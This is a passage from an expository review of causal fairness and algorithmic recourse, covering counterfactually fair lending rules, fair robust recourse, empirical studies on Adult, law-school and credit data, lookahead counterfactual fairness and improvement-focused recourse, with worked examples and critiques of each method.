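| None | X − 10A ≥ 40 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Occupation only | X − 4A ≥ 40 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| All of it | X ≥ 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

When the bank rejects both twins, the raises they need differ by the part of the group effect that the bank permits. The person with A = 0 needs the same raise however much of the effect the bank permits, so permitting more helps only the twin. The person with A = 0 benefits only in comparison with a rule that fixes U at its original value, under which no raise would count.

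The choice of baseline also affects what people have to do. If the bank used A = 1 as the baseline and kept its cut-off at 40, it would add 4 to the incomes of people with A = 0 instead. The twins in the middle row would then need 11 and 5. The difference would still be 6, but both would be closer to approval and the bank would approve more people.

How a lender removes the unfair part of the influence can matter as much for recourse as how much it removes. Chiappa and Gillam compare their method with one by Nabi and Shpitser that averages over every feature on an unfair path. Under that method, an applicant's own values for those features don't affect the prediction, so she gains nothing by improving them. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct the features and keep them in the classifier. In their linear example, each feature keeps its original weight, and the correction only subtracts a constant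 from the scores of one group, so improving a feature raises an applicant's score as much as it would without the correction. But like the bank's original fair rule, the correction can be wrong for someone who moves to a job with a fixed salary.

Kilbertus and colleagues also consider a more permissive approach, which accepts every path from A except those through a proxy. A proxy is a feature closely related to A, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home, that the modeller thinks should not affect the decision. To remove a proxy's influence, they adjust the classifier so that the proxy's direct effect cancels its effect through other features.

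This can rule out some kinds of advice. Suppose a bank treats neighbourhood as a proxy, and moving to a particular area (P = 1) raises a person's income X by 3. The bank would base its decision on X − 3P. An applicant who earned 3 more by moving there would be no closer to a loan, although earning 3 more without moving would help. The bank avoids rewarding people for leaving their neighbourhood, but it also ignores income that could help repay the loan.

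Data alone cannot determine which causal paths are legitimate. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) leaves the choice of resolving variables to modellers and stakeholders. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after someone has chosen these variables, statistics about the data cannot in general reveal whether a classifier shows unresolved discrimination, because two different causal graphs can produce the same data when only one of them contains such discrimination.

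People can disagree even about Berkeley. Loftus and colleagues say that treating department choice as fair is a "judgement call". The researchers who first analysed the admissions data thought women's upbringing and education had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

The usual argument for accepting department choice is that applicants choose freely. Recourse gives lenders a reason to extend this argument to any feature people can change, because advice depends on those features. But being able to change a feature does not show that someone started from a fair position. The bank's applicant can raise her income, yet she starts 10 behind her twin because of her group. A bank also has a commercial reason to call income legitimate, because income predicts repayment.

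### Requiring advice that works for both twins

Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, leave the classifier unchanged and change what counts as acceptable advice. They first prove that, for linear classifiers and linear causal models, if nobody can change A, recourse can be individually fair only if the total effect of A on the classifier's score is zero. Twins' scores differ by exactly this effect, so if it isn't zero and both twins are rejected, one is further from the boundary.

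They call this "the first challenge in defining the fair recourse problem", because forcing the effect to zero reduces accuracy. They overstate the condition when they say it restricts the classifier to non-descendants of A. The bank's rule X − 10A ≥ 40 uses income, a descendant of A, and still meets the condition because the effect of A through income cancels its direct effect.

Their alternative builds on robust recourse, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues developed to handle small errors or changes in a person's features. Robust advice has to work for the person as recorded and for everyone within a distance Δ of them. Ehyaei and colleagues redefine this distance so that a difference in A counts as zero. A person's counterfactual twin is then within any Δ, so robust advice must also work for the twin.

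They define fair robust recourse, which they abbreviate to FARO, as the cheapest such advice as Δ shrinks to zero. They prove that, in linear models,

cost of fair robust recourse = the highest ordinary cost of recourse among the person and their twins

A person and their twin have the same highest cost, so their new costs are equal. Recourse was already individually fair if and only if the new cost equals the old one for everyone.

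Under the bank's blind rule, the twins who earn 25 and 35 would ordinarily need to earn 15 and 5 more, respectively. Advice to earn 5 more would fail for the twin on 25, so the bank has to tell both to earn 15 more. If it also wanted the advice to work when either twin's income was off by up to 1, it would tell both to earn 16 more.

The cost of recourse is now equal on paper, but only because the bank has raised it for the twin on 35, who had it easier. The twin on 25 gains nothing, and the twin on 35 has no reason to follow the advice, because the classifier hasn't changed and would still approve her at 40. Gupta and colleagues had already rejected a similar idea, equalising costs by recommending harder actions, because people can still choose easier ones. They concluded that the boundary itself has to move. A lender could enforce the higher requirement by refusing the twin at 40, but it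 would then be using a different classifier, with a higher cut-off for her group.

The method also depends on expressing advice as an amount to add. If the bank could advise people to reach an income of 40, the same advice would work for both twins, but one would again have to raise their income by 15 and the other by 5.

The guarantee also leaves out people who have already suffered discrimination. Ehyaei and colleagues define the "unfair area" as everyone whose twin receives a different decision. They prove that, in linear models, fair robust recourse exists for everyone outside this area, provided that people can change at least one relevant feature by any amount. Under the blind rule, the unfair area contains everyone with A = 0 who earns at least 30 but less than 40, and everyone with A = 1 who earns at least 40 but less than 50. The bank's original applicant earns 35 and her approved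 twin earns 45, so the guarantee covers neither of them. If the bank applied the definition of fair robust recourse to them anyway, it would have to tell the twin to earn 5 more, even though she is already approved.

Another problem is that Ehyaei and colleagues measure cost as the total change in a person's features, including changes that follow without further effort. In the example by Karimi and colleagues, an applicant who got a $10,000 raise automatically saved $3,000 of it. This measure would count the extra savings as a further burden.

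In experiments on 10,000 simulated people, Ehyaei and colleagues divided the largest difference in recourse cost between twins by the average recourse cost. Across several classifiers and causal models, this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 3.40 for ordinary recourse and from 0.36 to 2.25 for ordinary robust recourse. It was always zero for fair robust recourse, as the definition guarantees.

Ordinary robustness does less for fairness than these ratios suggest. Under the paper's formula for linear models, protecting against small errors adds the same amount to both twins' costs, so the difference between them doesn't change. The ratio falls only because the average cost rises. Robustness implies fairness here only because the new definition of distance treats twins as if they were the same person.

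They also examined more than 195,000 census records from California, using models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Recourse generally took more effort for women than it would have for their male twins, even though similar shares of men and women earned above that amount. Fair robust recourse removed the difference by raising the lower level of effort to match the higher one. A woman who had faced the higher level would therefore need as much effort as before, and her male twin would receive more demanding advice.

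## Do common fairness corrections make recourse fairer on real data?

The studies that measured the fairness of both decisions and recourse all found that correcting the decisions alone does not guarantee fair recourse. Making decisions fairer between groups narrowed the gap in the difficulty of recourse in some experiments and widened it in others. The clearest improvements came from methods that accounted for this difficulty while training the classifier.

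Most of this evidence concerns statistical fairness, which requires equal approval rates across groups, or equal true positive rates (the share of qualified people whom the classifier approves). None of the studies tested a counterfactually fair classifier on real data, so they are only indirect evidence about counterfactual fairness. Equal approval rates often occur alongside counterfactual fairness but don't prove it, as the appraisal example showed.

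### Leaving out the protected attributes

The simplest correction is to hide the protected attributes from the classifier. Von Kügelgen and colleagues did this in their Adult case study, using a logistic regression that classified 78.4 per cent of people correctly. They picked 80 rejected people, ten from each of the eight combinations of sex, age band and nationality. For each person and each of their seven counterfactual twins, they used a causal model to search for the easiest action that would reverse the decision.

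Average costs differed by as much as 33.32 between groups. The average difference between a person and a twin was 24.32, and the largest was 61.53. The groups furthest apart in causal cost were older American women and older non-American women. Measuring distance instead would have shown the largest gap between older American men and older non-American women.

The most extreme case is the married, non-American woman described earlier, who works 25 hours a week. She is advised to work 92 hours a week, more than 13 hours a day with no days off. The table compares her with four of her twins.

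| Person | Cheapest action found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | work 92 hours a week | 67.0 |
| Had she been under 38 | some college, self-employment, 92 hours a week | 68.0 |
| Had she been a man | self-employment, 92 hours a week | 61.7 |
| Had she been American | professional degree, private employer | 6.4 |
| Had she been an American man | professional degree, private employer | 5.5 |

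Changing only her nationality removes nearly all of the difference. The classifier doesn't use nationality as an input, but it does use her education, job and working hours, which nationality affects in the causal model.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The costs in the table match changes in raw units, so going from 25 to 92 hours has a cost of 67. Education seems to count as one unit per level, so a professional degree that takes years to earn has a lower cost than working seven more hours a week. A scale that gave more weight to years of study could shrink the gap considerably. But the twins seem to have different options, because on this scale the search would have recommended a professional degree to the woman if that had been enough, and apparently it was not.

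With only ten people per group, the group averages are also rough, and the largest difference among eight groups will tend to look big by chance. The classifier was not counterfactually fair either, since all five of its inputs are descendants of the protected attributes. The case study therefore shows that blindness to the protected attributes is not enough for fair recourse, a weaker result than showing that counterfactual fairness is not enough.

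### Equalising approval rates

Cavus and Yardimci tested corrections that go further than blindness. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and gradient-boosted trees on four credit datasets and the Adult data, with and without three changes to the training data:

- reweighting, which makes under-represented combinations of group and outcome count for more;
- uniform resampling, which repeats records from under-represented groups;
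- preferential resampling, which repeats or drops records of people close to the approval threshold.

They then took up to 50 rejected people from each group in each dataset and used three search methods to find nearby profiles that the model would approve. This produced 3,357 counterfactual explanations. The main measure was the proximity gap, the difference between the groups' average distances to those profiles on a scale from 0 to 1.

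Reweighting raised the average proximity gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and uniform resampling raised it to 0.0125. Yet both often made the decisions fairer. On the home-equity data, for example, reweighting the logistic regression brought the ratio of the two groups' true positive rates from 1.33 to 1.00. Cavus and Yardimci suspect, but did not test, that reweighting moves the approval threshold into regions with few records from the disadvantaged group, so its members would need larger changes to be approved.

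After reweighting, the gap is about 60 per cent larger but still only about 1 per cent of the scale. Part of it may be noise. A gap that favours the disadvantaged group counts as zero, so random differences between samples can only push the average up. In the German credit data, each comparison used just 14 rejected people from one group and 22 from the other.

Preferential resampling more than halved the gap in how far the recommended profiles landed beyond the approval threshold, from 0.200 to 0.0925, and lowered the gap in how many features people had to change. Cavus and Yardimci conclude that it improves both kinds of fairness, but their statistical tests found no significant difference between the corrections on either of these gaps, only on the proximity gap.

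Preferential resampling also made true positive rates less equal in the Adult data. Without any correction, the models approved women about a third as often as men, and resampling brought that ratio to between 0.92 and 1.12. But among people who earned over $50,000, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's (the ratio of true positive rates) rose from just over 0.9 to between 1.61 and 1.77. The study treats ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 as fair, so this second ratio was within the fair range before the correction and above it afterwards.

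A counterfactually fair classifier could fail the same test. If it approved men and women at the same rate, as the bank's fair rule does with its two groups, but a larger share of the men had high recorded incomes, it would usually have to reject a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the difference in recorded incomes is unfair.

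### Equalising error rates

Barrainkua and colleagues use two measures in place of average cost:

expected cost for a group = average cost among its rejected members × (1 − approval rate)

social burden = average cost among its wrongly rejected members × (1 − true positive rate)

On simulated data from von Kügelgen and colleagues, the first formula made FairSVM, the classifier trained to equalise average distances, look less fair. The two groups' average costs looked similar, but one group's expected cost was much higher because FairSVM rejected more of its members.

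The second formula shows that groups with equal true positive rates can still have unequal burdens. Suppose a classifier approves 80 per cent of qualified people in both groups, but the wrongly rejected face an average recourse cost of 2 in one group and 5 in the other. The groups' social burdens are then 0.4 and 1.0. A lender could close this gap by making recourse harder for the first group, which would help nobody, so Barrainkua and colleagues also report the highest burden of any group.

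They trained a neural network on the Adult data and compared it with a version whose decisions they adjusted afterwards to equalise true positive rates, and with their own method, MISOB (minimax social burden). They repeated this on ten random splits of the data with three ways of finding recourse. Growing Spheres samples points further and further from a person until it finds one that the classifier approves. The second method follows the classifier's gradient, and the third, CCHVAE, uses a generative model to look for realistic profiles. The table gives the social burden for men or women, whichever is higher.

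| Way of finding recourse | No correction | Equal true positive rates | MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 4.73 | 24.46 | 2.59 |
| Gradient search | 1.29 | 1.65 | 0.79 |
| CCHVAE | 6.43 | 12.97 | 4.18 |

Equalising true positive rates appears to have made the burden five times as heavy under Growing Spheres, but the comparison is weak. In the adjusted model, the lower of the two rates was 0.00, and so was the gap between them. The model had equalised the rates by approving practically no qualified person of either sex, and no lender would use it. The figure of 24.46 also has a standard deviation of 25.08.

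The results for racial groups are not reassuring either. The adjusted model's lowest true positive rate was 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.51, which is about the maximum for a rate between 0 and 1. The model probably approved almost everyone in some runs and almost no one in others. That is hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy of 80 per cent, since only about a quarter of the people in the Adult data earn over $50,000.

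Boxer and Neill (2025) ran a more informative test in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*. They added fairness penalties during training instead of adjusting decisions afterwards. One of their three datasets covers American law students. The task is to predict who will do better than average in the first year, and the groups compared are Black and white students. Recourse has to respect limits on what people can change and account for causal effects between features. The table gives averages over 50 runs for a small neural network. Balanced error is the mean of two error rates, one for students who did better than average and one for those who did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

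| What the training penalised | Balanced error | Rejected students with recourse | Difference between groups in having recourse | Average cost | Cost gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 41.4% | 76.6% | 50.7 points | 0.194 | 0.298 |
| Errors and unequal error rates | 45.4% | 66.1% | 9.7 points | 0.215 | 0.071 |
| Errors and unequal average cost | 41.9% | 68.1% | 93.1 points | 0.149 | 0.343 |
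| Errors, unequal error rates and unequal average cost | 44.7% | 84.8% | 6.2 points | 0.180 | 0.051 |
| Errors and burden (the joint method) | 45.0% | 100% | 0 points | 0.119 | 0.018 |

Equalising error rates cut the cost gap by about three quarters, from 0.298 to 0.071, without using any information about recourse. So a correction to decisions can make recourse much fairer. But this correction also reduced the share of rejected students with any recourse from 77 to 66 per cent, and raised the average cost for those who had it.

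The cost gap also narrowed in the other two datasets, but by much less, from 0.018 to 0.015 on German credit data and from 0.026 to 0.018 on simulated mortgage applications. The law-school classifier had far more room for improvement because, when trained only to avoid errors, it wrongly rejected one racial group at a rate 71 percentage points higher than the other. Cavus and Yardimci may have found no such benefit partly because they started with small gaps in recourse.

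### Putting recourse into the training

Penalising unequal recourse directly can make recourse less equal if the penalty uses the wrong measure. In the law-school table, the classifier trained to equalise average cost had a larger cost gap than the one trained only to avoid errors. Average cost leaves out people who have no recourse, and under this classifier nearly all the rejected members of one group had recourse, while almost none in the other group did. In some runs nobody in one of the groups had recourse, so the cost gap could not be calculated, and the 0.343 in the table is an average over the remaining runs.

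MISOB avoids comparing groups. It begins with an ordinary classifier, finds the cost of recourse for every qualified person whom the classifier rejects, and retrains with more weight on the people who face the highest costs. It then repeats the process. Each person's weight is

weight = 1 + α × N × (person's burden ÷ total burden)

where N is the number of people in the training data and α sets how much burden counts. Barrainkua and colleagues used α = 0.3. In a dataset of 1,000 people, someone who bears 1 per cent of the total burden would then get a weight of 4, so a mistake about that person would count four times as much as a mistake about someone with no burden. MISOB never uses protected attributes, and an auditor can check the same trained model for any set of groups.

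It produced the lowest worst-group burden in all nine combinations of groups and ways of finding recourse. For men and women under Growing Spheres, the lower of the two groups' true positive rates rose from 0.32 to 0.55, and accuracy rose from 81 to 82 per cent. Accuracy began to fall only when α exceeded about 0.5.

The gap between the sexes' approval rates, however, widened. The lower rate rose from 6 to 10 per cent and the higher from 13 to 26 per cent. If the original gap reflected an unfair influence of sex on the features, MISOB may well have moved the classifier further from counterfactual fairness while making recourse less burdensome for everyone.

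Boxer and Neill use a broader definition of burden that covers everyone. It is 0 for people the classifier approves and 1 for people it rejects without recourse. For everyone else it rises with the cost of recourse c, as

burden = (e^(c/λ) − 1) ÷ (e^(c/λ) + 1)

With their setting of λ = 0.1, a cost of 0.05 gives a burden of about 0.24, and a cost of 0.2 gives about 0.76. Someone whose recourse has a very high cost counts almost the same as someone with no recourse, so the classifier can't improve its score by taking recourse away from the people who find it hardest, as it could when the penalty depended on average cost.

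They also define a person's excess burden as the amount by which their burden exceeds their counterfactual twin's, or zero if it doesn't. Training minimises the sum of errors, burden, excess burden, and the difference between the groups' average excess burdens. The method calculates that difference separately for people with good and bad recorded outcomes, because otherwise it could balance qualified people in one group against unqualified people in the other.

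Of the methods tested on real data here, this one comes closest to combining the two standards. If the classifier rejects someone and approves their twin, the rejected person has an excess burden, so the penalty pushes the classifier towards giving both the same decision. It doesn't require the same decision, because training can also reduce the penalty by making recourse easier for the rejected person. Boxer and Neill chose not to require equality between twins because, as they note, that could leave very few features to use, as it would on the law-school data.

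On the law-school data, the joint method gave every rejected student recourse and almost closed the cost gap. It reduced the largest difference in cost between rejected twins from 0.600 to 0.140, but equalising error rates alone lowered it slightly more, to 0.133. On the German credit data, the largest difference was 0.135 for a classifier trained only to avoid errors, 0.069 with equal error rates, and 0.034 with the joint method.

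These improvements came with a considerable loss of predictive value, which matters because low-effort, equal recourse is much easier to offer when decisions don't have to be informative. On the law-school data, the ordinary classifier's balanced error was 8.6 percentage points better than guessing, while the joint classifier's was only 5 points better. On the simulated mortgage data, all the classifiers had a balanced error between 50 and 52 per cent, no better than tossing a coin.

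When Boxer and Neill penalised only errors and burden, 98.5 per cent of rejected law students had recourse, and the balanced error rose only from 41.4 to 41.7 per cent. The cost gap stayed high, at 0.215. For this dataset, then, ensuring that people had recourse reduced accuracy much less than making recourse equal did.

### The same decision for different reasons

A classifier may treat two similar people alike but rely on different features for each. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, looked for this in models trained with common fairness corrections. They matched each person with the member of the other group who had the same recorded outcome and the most similar financial features, such as loan amount and duration. They then compared how much each feature contributed to the two predictions. The method uses no causal model, so the matches are real people,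 not counterfactual twins.

On the German credit data, an ordinary neural network gave 67.9 per cent of people the same decision as a match, but for different reasons. That share rose to about 90 per cent under three of the five fairness corrections tested. Training a network with a penalty on such differences reduced it to 17.1 per cent.

The rise to 90 per cent came from matched people receiving the same decision more often, which moved them from the category "different decision, different reasons" to "same decision, different reasons". The average difference in reasoning hardly changed, at 0.56 for the ordinary network and 0.54 or 0.55 under the three corrections, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise is therefore not evidence that fairness corrections make a model's reasoning more discriminatory. Two of the three corrected models were also poor at telling good borrowers from bad ones, so their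 reasons may not have meant much.

Different reasons can lead to different advice, but this study did not measure how much effort recourse takes. Equal reasons would not guarantee equal effort either. In the income example, the classifier uses only income, so income is the only possible reason for any decision, yet one twin has to raise it by twice as much as the other. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also argue that giving features equal importance across groups does not ensure that people are equally able to act on explanations.

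### Changing the advice instead of the classifier

Part of a measured gap in recourse may come from the method used to search for advice. Cavus and Yardimci found some significant differences between their three search methods, but none between their three types of model. One method, What-If, gives a rejected person the profile of the most similar approved person in the training data. It tends to work badly for groups with few records, because the closest match may be very different from the rejected person. MOC, an evolutionary search that can combine feature values freely, brought the gaps in distance and in the number of changes close to zero on all five datasets.

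An auditor who used only What-If could therefore blame a classifier for differences that a better search would remove. But MOC's results may also be too favourable. All three methods found advice for every rejected person, even on the home-equity data, where Kothari and colleagues had found many fixed predictions. Such advice is easy to find when features can be combined freely, but a real applicant may be unable to achieve many of those combinations.

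In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) made fairness a goal of the search for changes to recommend. They began with classifiers already trained to have similar approval and error rates across groups. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, then built a list of up to five changes to offer everyone the classifier had rejected. The program scored higher when more people could reverse their decision with a change on the list, when success rates were similar in both groups, and when the changes were small.

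The tests used the Adult data, risk scores from criminal justice and predictions of Alzheimer's disease. Across all versions, the groups' success rates differed by between 0 and 11.1 percentage points. Small differences did not always mean good results. In one version for the Alzheimer's data, the program had to offer both groups the same number of widely effective changes. The success rates were 61.6 and 61.1 per cent, so almost four in ten people in each group had no change on the list that worked for them. When each person could instead choose their own best option, the rates were 87 and 83 per cent.

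DiCE, which tailors its explanations to each person and ignores fairness between groups, found a working change for every person in both the Alzheimer's and the Adult data. A shared list of changes makes the options easy to compare, but a fixed set will not suit everyone.

Some of the features treated as actionable are also questionable. In the criminal-justice data, they include a person's age at their latest arrest, which someone could raise only by getting arrested again. In the Alzheimer's data, they include scores on tests of memory and daily functioning, and a better score might change the prediction without changing the disease.

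Making the list of suggestions fairer doesn't change the classifier. If the easiest action that works takes more effort for one group, a new list can't reduce that effort. It also can't give recourse to people who have none.

Comparing success rates may be more useful for auditing. Ezzeddine and colleagues adapted their measures from FACTS, a framework that looks for unequal recourse in subgroups. FACTS finds common combinations of characteristics in the data, splits the people who share each combination by protected attribute, and compares how often the same action would work for each group. This can reveal differences that an overall average hides. Rejected men and women could need the same effort on average to reverse the decision, even if, among part-time workers without a degree, working ten more hours a week would reverse it for 60 per cent of the men and only 20 per cent of the women.

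This kind of check avoids having to decide how many hours of work are equivalent to a degree, the choice that makes the costs in the Adult case study hard to interpret. But an auditor who examines hundreds of subgroups will find some large differences by chance, and would need to confirm them on new data. An action that works equally often for men and women may also be harder for one group to carry out. For example, working ten more hours a week is harder for someone who already spends those hours caring for a child.

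## Do fair decisions stay fair after people act on them?

Decisions can stay fair even if the people they affect remain unequal. If the bank's applicant and her counterfactual twin both follow the advice to earn 5 more, the bank approves both, but their incomes still differ by 10.

Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a standard that this bank would fail. Write Y for a person's true status, such as their ability to repay a loan, and Y′ for their status after they have responded to the classifier's prediction. A classifier satisfies lookahead counterfactual fairness if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every possible status y and every alternative value a′,

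P(Y′(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y′(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

This is the formula for counterfactual fairness with future status in place of the decision. When the record determines the background variables exactly, the formula requires a person and their twin to end up with the same status.

### The same effort and an old gap

The main example in the paper has one feature:

X = U₁

Y = U₂ + X + A

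A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U₁ and U₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The predictor U₁ + U₂ is counterfactually fair because it uses only background variables, and it has the lowest squared error of any predictor based on them. In Zuo and colleagues' model, unlike most of the causal models described earlier, effort changes the background variables. People move each variable in the direction that raises their prediction, and move it further the more steeply the prediction rises. Here each unit of U₁ or U₂ adds one unit to the prediction, so everyone raises both by 1 and their status rises by 2.

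The table follows a person with U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = −0.1.

| | Prediction before | Status before | Prediction after | Status after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person (A = −1) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Their twin (A = 1) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The predictions match before and after, so the classifier remains counterfactually fair however often it runs. The gap in status is 2 throughout.

Zuo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that people's responses depend only on their background variables and the prediction, and that A already affects status, and conclude that every counterfactually fair classifier violates the lookahead standard. Twins have the same background variables and get the same prediction, so they respond the same way and still have the same background variables afterwards. But their status also depends on A, so their statuses still differ.

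The last step holds only if A still makes a difference at the new values, an assumption the theorem leaves out. Suppose twins score 85 and 95 on a test marked out of 100, and both then study enough to add 20 points. Both now score 100, so the gap is gone. A gap can also grow. Suppose status is (2 − A)U, like income in the earlier example, and both twins raise U from 1 to 2. The twin with A = 0 goes from 2 to 4 and the other from 1 to 2, so the gap doubles.

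### Is the classifier to blame?

In the main example, the gap existed before anyone used the classifier, and the classifier didn't widen it. In a simulation by Zuo and colleagues, a linear model with no fairness constraint left exactly the same gap as a counterfactually fair one. It would be odd to blame the fair classifier for a gap that would exist without it. The theorem is better read as showing a limit of equal treatment, which is that giving twins the same incentive usually can't close a gap that already exists between them.

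The classifier is more clearly at fault when the decision does harm. Zuo and colleagues describe a person who can repay a loan and a twin who can't. A counterfactually fair lender gives both the same chance of a loan. If both get one, the twin defaults and ends up with a worse credit score, so the gap between them widens. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because what happens to a borrower depends on their ability to repay as well as on the prediction. The lender chose to make the loan that left the twin worse off, even though it didn't create the original difference between the two.

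In either case, closing the gap generally requires treating twins differently. Where the theorem holds and a gap exists, no classifier can meet both standards, so a lender has to choose between giving twins the same decision now and having them reach equal status later.

### Training a classifier to close the gap

Zuo and colleagues show how to choose the second option when the causal model is linear. Their predictor is

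Ŷ = p₁Y̌² + p₂Y̌ + p₃ + h(U)

where Y̌ is the status of the person's twin and h is any function of the background variables. Training chooses p₂, p₃ and h to make the predictions accurate, but p₁ has to be

p₁ = 1 ÷ (2ηK)

where η is how strongly people respond to the prediction and K is the sum of the squared effects of the background variables on status.

The squared term makes the prediction rise more steeply for someone whose twin is better off, which gives that person a stronger incentive to improve. With this value of p₁, each person's status rises by their twin's current status plus an amount that is the same for both. Both therefore end up at the sum of their original statuses plus that amount.

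In the main example, K is 2, so p₁ is ¼ if η is 1. For illustration, p₂ and p₃ are zero here, and h is U₁ + U₂. The person with a status of −0.8 raises each background variable by 1.6, and the twin with a status of 1.2 raises each by 0.6. Both end up at 2.4. But their predictions before they act are 0.56 and 0.36, so the classifier is no longer counterfactually fair.

The definition does not require anyone to become better off. For example, twins whose background variables add up to −1.5 have statuses of −2.5 and −0.5. Under the same predictor, the first improves to −1, but the second gets a higher prediction by getting worse and falls to −1. A larger p₂ would prevent this, but training sets p₂ only for accuracy.

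The method also depends on knowing how strongly people respond. By the paper's equations, half of the gap remains if they respond half as strongly as the lender assumed, and if they respond twice as strongly, the gap is as large as before but in the other direction. People would also have to know how steeply their prediction rises, which depends on the status of a twin whom nobody can observe. Zuo and colleagues offer a relaxed standard that only requires the gap to shrink. Halving p₁ halves the gap, and for some nonlinear models they prove that the gap shrinks under further conditions.

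They compared their predictor with an unconstrained one and a counterfactually fair one. The law-school data are the records Kusner and colleagues used, with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives each predictor's mean squared error and the average gap between twins after they respond.

| Data | Error, unconstrained | Error, counterfactually fair | Error, lookahead | Gap, unconstrained | Gap, counterfactually fair | Gap, lookahead |
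|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 0.036 | 0.520 | 0.064 | 1.296 | 1.296 | 0.000 |
| Law-school grades | 0.393 | 0.496 | 0.529 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Loan amounts | 13,520 | 25,960 | 27,330 | 11.75 | 11.79 | 0.001 |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 0.012 | 0.329 | 5.298 | 1.084 | 0.932 | 0.124 |

On the linear simulated data, the lookahead predictor is far more accurate than the counterfactually fair one, because a twin's status and the background variables together reveal a person's group, and counterfactual fairness rules out relying on that. On the two real datasets, it is slightly less accurate, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Its error there is higher than an unconstrained predictor's, by 35 per cent for grades and by about 100 per cent for loans. On the nonlinear data, its error is 16 times that of the counterfactually fair predictor, and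 some of the gap remains.

The initial law-school gap between twins hardly matters. It was 0.026 on a grade scale from −4 to 4, while the typical prediction error was about 0.7. For the loan data, the "status" was the size of the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. No student or borrower in these datasets responded to a prediction. Zuo and colleagues calculated everyone's future status from the response they had assumed, so the zeros in the last column confirm their algebra but are little evidence of how people behave.

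### Getting approved without becoming qualified

In this model, effort that raises someone's prediction also raises their true status, because it changes the causes of that status. Real advice often raises the prediction without raising the true status. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) distinguishes acceptance, which reverses the decision, from improvement, which reverses the outcome the decision is meant to predict.

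Their example is a hospital that admits visitors without a test certificate if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. The model uses vaccination status and symptoms. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but would be just as likely to be infected, because symptoms are an effect of infection, not a cause. Getting vaccinated would lower the risk of infection.

Other features are linked to the outcome only through a common cause. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine an insurer whose model rates minivan owners as lower risk because defensive drivers tend to own minivans. A reckless driver who buys one gets a better prediction without driving any more safely.

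Improvement-focused recourse looks for the action that solves

minimise cost(θ; x) subject to P(Y = 1 after θ | x) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 0.95. Ordinary causal recourse instead requires the classifier's approval. The new method recommends changing only the causes of Y, since changing anything else would not affect Y. To tailor advice to one person, it needs the full causal model, including the equation for Y. If only the causal graph is known and there are no unmeasured common causes, it can estimate the average effect among people who share the features that the action does not affect.

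König and colleagues tested the method on four simulated datasets, using 200 people in each of ten runs. In one dataset, the task is to predict whether programmers have senior-level skills from their experience, education and GitHub activity. The table gives results for three of the datasets from the full version of *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), with a target of 95 per cent. "Other models" are models of similar accuracy trained on the same data.

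| Dataset | Type of advice | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by other models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid screening | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |
| Every feature a cause | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
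| Every feature a cause | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |

Under ordinary recourse, the advice to the programmers was to work on their GitHub profiles, for instance by adding more commits (saved changes to code). Everyone who did so was accepted without becoming more skilled. Under the improvement-focused method, the advice was to get a degree or more experience. This took about 100 times as much effort, but that figure depends on the researchers' choice of scale, which counts one more level of education the same as 50,000 commits.

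Even when every feature was a cause of the outcome, ordinary recourse led only about half of people to improve. It recommends the easiest action that wins approval, and the classifier approved anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome.

In the Covid data, other models accepted people who had only changed their symptoms almost as often as the original did. But those models had learned from data in which nobody had yet acted on advice. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König and colleagues retrained models on data that included people who had followed advice. In a test based on college admissions, where the model predicted first-year grades, acceptance fell by nearly 80 per cent among people who followed ordinary advice but did not change among those who followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had made it easier to change things that don't affect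 grades than things that do, so the size of the drop reflects a setting that favours gaming.

Advice to change a cause can also backfire. In the earlier software-engineering example, most people who followed the advice to get a degree remained unqualified. If they make up only a fifth of the new training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including earlier graduates who never needed advice. Improvement-focused recourse with a target of 95 per cent would not have recommended the degree to the people who followed the advice.

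Some researchers change the classifier as well as the advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) designs the two together and reports better predictions and much less incentive to game the classifier. In the game-theoretic model of *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), stricter institutions tell applicants what to change and check for cheating, which can lead all applicants to improve.

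### What a lender with a fair rule can promise

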